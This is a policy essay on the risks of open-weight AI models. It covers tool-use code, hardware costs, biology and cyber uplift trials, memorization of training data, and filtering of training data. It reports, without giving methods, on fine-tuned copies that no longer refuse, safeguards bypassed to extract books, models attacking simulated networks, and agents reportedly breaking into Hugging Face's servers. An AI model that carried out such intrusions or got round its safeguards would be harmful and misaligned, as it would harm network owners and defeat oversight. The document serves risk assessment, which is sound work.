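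A language model by itself only produces text. Tool-use code connects it to other programs, such as a web browser or a program that runs other code. The tool-use code gives the model a description of the available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use one, the code carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished or the code reaches a limit. Some of this software also stores notes, splits a task into parts, or checks the work and tries again.

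Tools and better prompts do not change a model's weights, but they can change what people can do with them. A model that cannot calculate reliably can use a calculator, and a model that writes faulty programs can run them, read the error messages and correct its mistakes. Mosk describes Mythos Preview reading a program's code, forming hypotheses about where it might fail, testing them and returning a working exploit. It can do the testing only because software around the model lets it run programs. *PoCEvolve*, which generates proofs of concept from published repairs, relies on improving the prompts given to a model. The size of the gain varies, and tools will not help much if a model is too weak to choose a sensible next step.

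Tool-use code can therefore be a significant release even when it contains no attack and its author has never trained a model. It raises the capability of weights that are already public, including copies that their developers can no longer withdraw or update. It is also much easier to run than training code, because anyone who can run the model can probably run the code around it. A risk assessment done when the weights came out may not anticipate what later tools could add, even if it allows for fine-tuning, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes.

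The same tool-use code often works with hosted models, but there the host keeps its control over how people use the model.

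## What a downloaded model lets an unskilled person do

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its language model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. To use them, a person has to download the file, install a program that can run it, find hardware with enough memory, type a request and decide what to do with the output. The first three steps take money and some skill with computers. Whether the user also needs to understand the subject depends largely on whether the model gives advice or does the task itself.

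### The file and the program that runs it

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. They would take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The table repeats the calculation for smaller models. The last column gives the smallest number of 80-gigabyte processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that could hold the 4-bit version.

| Model | Weights | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | 80-gigabyte processors at 4 bits |
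|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 203 GB | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| A model for one graphics card | 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | 1 |

The 15-gigabyte model would also fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. That leaves some room for the working memory a model needs, which grows with the length of the conversation. Kimi K3 is about 93 times as large as the 15-gigabyte model.

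Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is more than the table's figure, partly because the number format also stores scaling factors. At 100 megabits per second, it would take about 35 hours. Others have already made smaller copies. One, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, rounds the weights more coarsely, and at 2.5 bits each they would take up about 875 gigabytes. Coarser rounding usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

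Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word), so it does about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all. This doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because different tokens use different weights and the computer must have access to all of them.

Moonshot's model card recommends several ready-made inference programs, so users do not have to write their own. Moonshot also offers Kimi Code, a tool-use program in which the user picks the model with a short command and then describes a task. Spreading a model of this size over many processors requires experience running servers, but for a model that fits on one graphics card, a desktop application can do nearly all the setup.

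### What the hardware costs

Holding the 1.56-terabyte file in memory takes 20 H100 processors, which in practice means three servers of eight. At about $25,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues used, the 24 processors would cost $600,000.

Renting is much cheaper. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal and colleagues) gives a 2023 rental price of 15 to 25 dollars an hour for a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors. Three servers would cost 45 to 75 dollars an hour, or 180 to 300 dollars for a four-hour session. At the same rates, the single processor that can hold Llama 2 70B would cost 2 to 3 dollars an hour. These figures are only a rough guide to what a renter would pay today, because rental prices have changed since 2023 and newer processors have more memory. Dell lists one of its servers with Nvidia's newer B300 processors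 as compatible with Kimi K3.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of long runs on hosted models. Processing 100 million tokens cost an estimated 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, at their developers' advertised prices. The same run cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A customer who pays by the token needs no hardware to run the model, but the host controls their use of it.

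Hardware costs keep casual users from running the largest models but would not stop someone prepared to spend a few hundred dollars. Anyone with a good gaming computer can run the smaller ones.

A downloaded model may still refuse some requests, because developers train their models to decline harmful ones. Users can instead download copies that others have altered to stop refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search for such copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. The count does not measure the quality of the copies, and many are probably variants of the same few models.

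### Early evidence about advice

The 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues was an early attempt to observe people using an altered open-weight model for a harmful purpose. The researchers gave 17 people Meta's original Llama 2 70B, the largest model with public weights at the time, and a copy that outside developers had trained to answer everything. That additional training cost about 200 dollars, compared with roughly 5 million dollars of computing for the original training. Participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They posed as an openly malicious person trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose because most people now have some immunity to its descendants.

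The original model almost always refused to help, while the altered copy nearly always tried. No participant gathered everything needed in one to three hours, although one came very close. The researchers then tested the altered model themselves and reported that it could lead a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes. That is hard for a beginner, and the participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations.

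The study could not show how much the model had helped, because participants could also search the web and no group had only the web. *Public Weights?* (2023), by a colleague of the researchers at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argues that the study mixed two claims: that other people can undo a model's safeguards once the weights are public, which it showed convincingly, and that the models of 2023 already made a pandemic easier to cause, which it could not show without a control group that had no language model. The colleague guessed that such a group would have done noticeably worse, but a prediction market put the chance of this at only 17 percent.

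### A randomized trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial that included the missing control group and had participants do the laboratory work instead of only planning it. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks, which together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial's virus was a harmless kind that laboratories use to carry genes.

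The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and nobody taught them to use the equipment. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample. The language models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

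The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two success rates had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

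The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would succeed. They calculated afterwards that, with the success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

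After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the models helped at all was 85.5 percent. Because the researchers designed this analysis after seeing the completion numbers, it carries less weight than the main measure. It is stronger evidence that the models did not multiply success several times over than that they helped.

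Results on individual tasks were similar. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The language-model group finished that task about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language-model group reached the step. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the language-model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

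The outcome surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted a success rate of 27 percent with language models and 12 percent without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Hong and colleagues' estimate of the uplift for a typical task is well below fivefold.

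### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which text conveys badly. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, consider skill, not knowledge, the main barrier for untrained people in much of biology. But their own trial had ten participants or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues. Professionals seem to face a similar limit. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

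Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. They looked at one step in the DNA task, done entirely on a computer, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method.

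That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, compared with 20 percent (12 of 60) for the whole task. The 41 percent could be too high for novices in general, since people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, much of the failure happened in planning, before any laboratory work.

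An expert would have noticed that the advice was wrong, but the novices could not check it, so they repeated the models' mistakes. A better model could make the comprehension step less necessary by being wrong less often. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written requests better. They did not run a new trial, so nobody yet knows how many more novices would succeed with these models.

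*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on results from older models. It found that many written biology tests no longer distinguish between recent models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that could matter for real risks. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* goes further, arguing that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their own knowledge into words. If so, better models will remove more of the barrier than Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest. Written tests cannot settle the question, and a new trial with current models would be much more informative.

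The laboratory trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, during which four frontier models came out. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who helped to run the trial proposed running trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if one of them finds a problem. This would work only if the developer can still change the model after release, which isn't possible once the weights are published.

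Hong and colleagues' trial is also an imperfect guide to what a downloaded model can do. Participants used hosted models, but with the classifiers switched off. This made the test more like using an altered download, where no outside filter checks requests. Participants did not have to acquire materials, equip a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a person acting alone would. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the subject outside the sessions.

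### Help with work on a computer

Novices do much better with a model when the whole task happens on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using language models and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions.

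Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to about 17 percent, so most answers were still wrong. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4.) Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. The experts could not use language models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Some participants had previously worked on testing language models.

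The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, which is the most relevant result for unskilled users. The novices sometimes made the answers worse. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that heavier use did not bring better results, although their participants also had to carry out the work by hand. Zhang and colleagues left the hosted models' ordinary safeguards in place, and 89.6 percent of participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

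A model can also improve people's work without teaching them anything. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a randomized trial with management consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. One group had access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and short training in using it. The other had training in public resources that data scientists use. Among the 487 who handed in work, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on a coding task, 20 on a statistics task and 17 on a prediction task. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks alone, so the consultants contributed something.

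Afterwards, both groups answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that those who had used it knew more. They were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which gives extra strength only while it is worn. In Ryle's terms, the consultants could perform for a while without acquiring the skill. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using it indefinitely, but may trust it in the wrong places if they cannot tell where it is unreliable.

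### When the model does the work

The user's skill matters less when a model acts as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. When a model only gives advice, the user acts on its mistakes, whereas an agent can often use error messages to correct its own mistakes without the user noticing. Laboratory work gives feedback much more slowly, often after days, and a novice has to see what went wrong and describe it to the model.

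AI agents are suited to cyberattacks because every step takes place on a computer. AISI tests how well models carry out these attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must find and carry out the steps by itself.

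In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. According to their joint assessment (CAISI, 2026), the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, reached step 11 on average. The strongest American models, all closed, reached step 28.5, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. Hosted models could therefore already do this more reliably than any downloadable model before Kimi K3 was released.

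One success in ten attempts gives only a loose estimate of the true success rate, which could be anything from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent. A low rate can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to try again. AISI estimates that a full run on GLM-5.2 costs 46 dollars, so ten runs would cost 460 dollars, although Kimi K3's price may differ. On a real network, however, each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

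The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure the attack could be completed. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Kimi K3 did worse on a harder kind of task, turning recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

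Safeguards had little influence on these results. The testers switched off the outside filters on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the public would find these models more restricted. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so for a downloaded model, the results without safeguards are close to what a user would get.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks published in June, gave a more cautious assessment of frontier systems, concluding that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from beginning to end. They missed hidden parts of the networks, set off decoys, and performed inconsistently from run to run. In July, though, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to CBS News, Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help investigate, because the safeguards on some closed models misclassified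 the work as an attack and blocked it.

A person using an agent for an attack supplies the decision, the target, the initial access and the money. In The Last Ones, that person would not need to know how any of the 32 steps works. But specialists at AISI and CAISI set up the models and the network, so the tests measure what a model can do when experts run it. A beginner may have trouble finding a way into a real network or noticing that an agent has got stuck. Uplift trials in biology use novices as participants, and a similar trial with novices directing cyber agents would show how much of the measured ability they could use.

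Agents may also reduce how much biology a person needs to understand, at least for work done on a computer. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents weaken an earlier division of the risks, in which language models made existing knowledge available to novices and specialized biological models extended what experts could do. They reason that an agent could modify or build a specialized biological tool for someone who could not do so alone. An agent could also choose DNA pieces, the step where so many participants in the laboratory trial went wrong. The novice would still have to handle the cells and liquids, unless a machine did that too. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not apply once people connect language models to tools that automate laboratory work.

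## Weights as a store of facts

A language model can give advice on biology or network security largely because its training text contained facts about them, and training left some of those facts in the weights. This is the best argument for calling weights a data hazard. If a file holds a pathogen's genetic sequence or the contents of a weapons manual, publishing the file spreads specific dangerous data, even though nobody can read the data directly. If this argument is right, keeping the dangerous data out of the weights should make them safe, and researchers can test whether it does.

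### From training text to weights and back

A model's weights start as random numbers. The training program feeds in a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. When many passages share a pattern, such as a rule of grammar, the adjustments reinforce one another. The same happens when one passage appears many times, and the model may end up giving a high probability to its exact words.

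A person has to run the model to retrieve anything from its weights. Given a prompt, the model calculates probabilities for the next token. The inference program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the prompt matches the start of a memorized passage, the most likely continuation is the rest of the passage. No part of the weights file corresponds to a page, and nobody can search it for a phrase. But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) reason in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that text a model can reproduce must be in its weights in some form, because there is nowhere else it could be.

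A model can also store a fact without storing any particular wording. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people, each with randomly chosen attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They distinguish this kind of storage from word-for-word memorization because a user can retrieve a fact by asking a question, such as when a certain person was born.

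### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the size of the model and the number of people described in its training data, up to 20 million. For each model, they calculated the fewest bits it would need to store to answer as accurately as it did. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

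In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used compression to measure how much a model can memorize. They count a string as memorized to the extent that having the model lets someone encode it in fewer bits. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and enlarged the dataset until the total number of bits saved stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

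These figures depend on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to a different family of models and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model during fine-tuning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of much lower capacity for real facts, by which a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorize everything in the public database Wikidata, even after 100 passes through the data.

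### A 300-page manual in a model of 20 billion parameters

A 300-page manual with 500 words per page and six characters per word, counting the space, has 900,000 characters, or 7.2 million bits as plain text. The table shows how many such manuals a model with 20 billion parameters could hold at each measured rate.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 72 billion bits (9 GB) | 10,000 |
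| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 40 billion bits (5 GB) | 5,600 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 20 billion bits (2.5 GB) | 2,800 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 15.6 billion bits (2 GB) | 2,200 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 14 billion bits (1.8 GB) | 1,900 |

At 2 bits per parameter, one manual would use about 0.02 percent of the model's capacity. Its facts alone would need even less room than its wording. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the 20.5 billion words of Wikipedia and the textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. At that rate, the manual's 150,000 words would contain about 100,000 bits, not counting any diagrams.

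The weights have plenty of room for the manual, but the rest of the training data uses the same capacity. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could memorize 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of its training data. A 150,000-word manual is about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 75 million of that dataset.

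How much a model retains of a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact came up about 1,000 times. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if they came up 100 times, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they came up 1,000 times. Labeling the useful text, as a web address labels a page, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. A model would probably retain very little of a manual that appeared once on an obscure website, but it might retain much of one that many sites quoted.

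Small chances of error also add up when a model reproduces a long passage. If it gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent, its chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent. Some errors may be harmless, but a wrong quantity can ruin a procedure. The novices in the laboratory trial could not tell when a model had given them the wrong plan, and someone relying on a model's imperfect recall of a manual would have the same problem.

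### Books in open weights

Cooper and colleagues tested how much text 14 open-weight models retain from 200 books in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that people shared online and several developers used for training. Moving through each book a few characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1 percent.

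Most models had memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which generally memorized the most, only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3 met the test. But the same model had memorized George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43 percent of the Harry Potter book, and those it would reproduce at least 1 percent of the time covered 91 percent. Given the first few words of the opening chapter, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the same measure stayed below 0.4 percent for every model.

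To test whether the models were producing the right words by chance, Cooper and colleagues also tried books published after the Llama models' training data ended. The only matches they found were copyright notices and popular quotations, which also appear in many other places. Longer prompts extracted more memorized text from the older books, but the gains shrank as the prompts grew. Cooper and colleagues consider their figures an undercount.

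Hosted models retain books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four, from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two continued a book's opening on request, and the other two did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The attempts did not always succeed. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tested Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. In 304 runs on genetic data from bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small loops of DNA), it measured how extraction varied with prompt length and other conditions. The term "data hazard" could apply literally to such a model, since a pathogen's genetic sequence is one of Bostrom's examples.

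In the copyright cases, plaintiffs have described language models as giant copying machines, and technology companies have replied that the weights contain only statistical correlations. Cooper and colleagues found that each description was right about some books. A weights file can likewise be a data hazard with respect to a famous document and contain almost nothing of an obscure one, and its developer cannot tell which documents it contains by inspecting it. Extraction tests can show that a document is present, but failing to extract a document does not prove that it is absent.

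### Leaving the dangerous text out of training

Removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model before publishing it is difficult because no one knows which weights to change. Unlearning methods train a model to lose certain knowledge, but a few hundred steps of further training usually bring it back. Several groups have therefore tried leaving the dangerous text out of the training data.

The leading test for language models is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched the training data for terms associated with dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. The stricter version discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 percent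 from a shorter final stage. A milder version used a trained classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restored many of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on harmless biology, as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice version, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder format in which a model had to judge each answer separately. On that format, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

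The filtered models also withstood attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than 100 dollars in computing for someone with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. The estimate is for a run as long as those the models withstood, so a full reversal might cost somewhat more.

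The dataset may be harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing one, whose creators spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. That dataset was fairly harmless, and a dangerous one could take much more expertise to assemble. With filtering, part of the difficulty is therefore again finding and understanding information, as it would be if nobody had released a model.

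Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology, the neighboring subject. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a leading unlearning method.

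Rathi and Radford filtered tokens because useful information gets into training data through documents about other things. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some of them contained scraps of French, and users could get basic French out of the model. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either discard a lot of harmless text or let such scraps through.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that one attempt at filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Overall, they conclude that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency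 from almost anywhere. If so, the data view applies to facts but not to behavior.

### Protein and genome models without viral data

Developers of biological models have acted as though their weights could be a data hazard. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a model trained on protein sequences, excluded many viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed its predictions for other proteins. They also report that Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the experiment could not show how much of the lost capability the fine-tuning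 restored.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They scored each model by the correlation, from -1 to 1, between its ranking of mutations and the mutations' measured effects. In the largest model, excluding all viral proteins from training lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins, but did not change the results on 186 experiments on other proteins. Excluding viral data also made more difference as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when it did not.

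Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. The restored models performed slightly worse on other proteins. The cost rose with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but the specialized models that biologists use are small. The sequences are public, so an attacker would not have to pay to assemble a dataset, an expense that might protect a filtered language model.

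The experiment has limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and the design they copied handles viral proteins worse than other protein models do. Most of the measured drop in performance came from the retrovirus family, which the unfiltered models handled best. The tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody has worked out how a lower score translates into a lower risk of harm.

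Part of this evidence supports the data view. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, performance dropped mainly on the removed families, so the models had not acquired the ability from related viruses. Keeping those sequences private might therefore protect against models trained without them.

Researchers who study filtering have also had to decide which of their own outputs are hazardous. Maiwald and colleagues, citing Bostrom, accept that their central conclusion, that people can cheaply reverse the effects of filtering, may be an information hazard. They published it but withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, which are weaker than other open models, but withheld the dataset of filtered text.

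### What a model can do without the data

Readers of a blueprint have to combine its contents with other information themselves, but a model can do part of this for its users. For example, it can add two numbers without having seen that sum in training, which Morris and colleagues use to distinguish generalization from memorization. They found that models memorize individual texts until their capacity is full. Once a dataset exceeds that capacity, models memorize individual texts less and learn general patterns instead. Developers now train most language models on far more text than the weights could hold, so much of what the weights store is probably not specific to any one document.

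A filter can remove every document on a subject and still leave information that bears on it. Casper and colleagues describe evidence that models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data, but leave open whether an unsafe capability could emerge from harmless documents that a filter has approved. In a small example with the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model still scored 0.091 higher after the same fine-tuning, so the non-viral data made up for only part of what the filter had removed.

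A user can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Non-experts would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Supplying the abstract was much less effective after the researchers added a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of the subject during use. No combination of safeguards held up against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

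O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is persuasive when the passage contains the answer, but less so when the material is long and technical, or when an agent does the searching and the user never sees the passage. Because a model can use facts it retrieves, a host could keep dangerous facts in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. A developer that publishes weights, however, cannot control what recipients connect to them.

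Computer security is the hardest case for the data view. Some researchers doubt that filtering could remove a model's ability to attack systems without damaging its ability to write and repair programs. Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, and the ordinary code that teaches a model to program also teaches it to recognize mistakes. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when hacking is so closely intertwined with defensive security. Rathi and Radford's medical filter reduced the model's biology ability only a little, but programming and hacking probably overlap more than medicine and biology do. A filter could still remove published exploits and descriptions of known flaws, but this would do little about a flaw announced after training, because a user could paste the advisory into the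 prompt.

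## Weights as a pattern to copy and modify

Someone who downloads a model can also train it on new data, combine it with a second model or shrink it to run on a cheaper computer, then publish the result for other people to change again. The new version keeps the old one's abilities and habits as well as its facts. Bostrom's template hazard, the risk from presenting a pattern that others can copy, may describe this risk better than his data hazard does.

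### Copying what nobody has put into words

Bostrom added templates to his list because data, ideas and attention do not cover every way information travels. Templates carry implicit information, such as an organizational structure that a competitor can copy without understanding it.

Weights are implicit in much the same way. Nobody wrote them, and no description of a model would let a reader reproduce them. A person who trains the model further starts with all the weights and changes only the behavior they want to change, without needing to know which numbers let it write French or make it apologize often.

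### Cheap ways to make a new model

Fine-tuning repeats the ordinary training procedure on far fewer examples, starting from the published weights. The model already has grammar and general knowledge, so it only has to learn what is different. Fine-tuning the altered copy of Llama 2 70B that Gopal and colleagues tested cost about 1/25,000 as much as the original training.

An adapter further reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged. A 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter sets two thin blocks beside it, each 4,096 by 16, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Multiplying the thin blocks together gives a full-sized correction to add to the original. The adapter file is small, but it works only with the model it was trained for.

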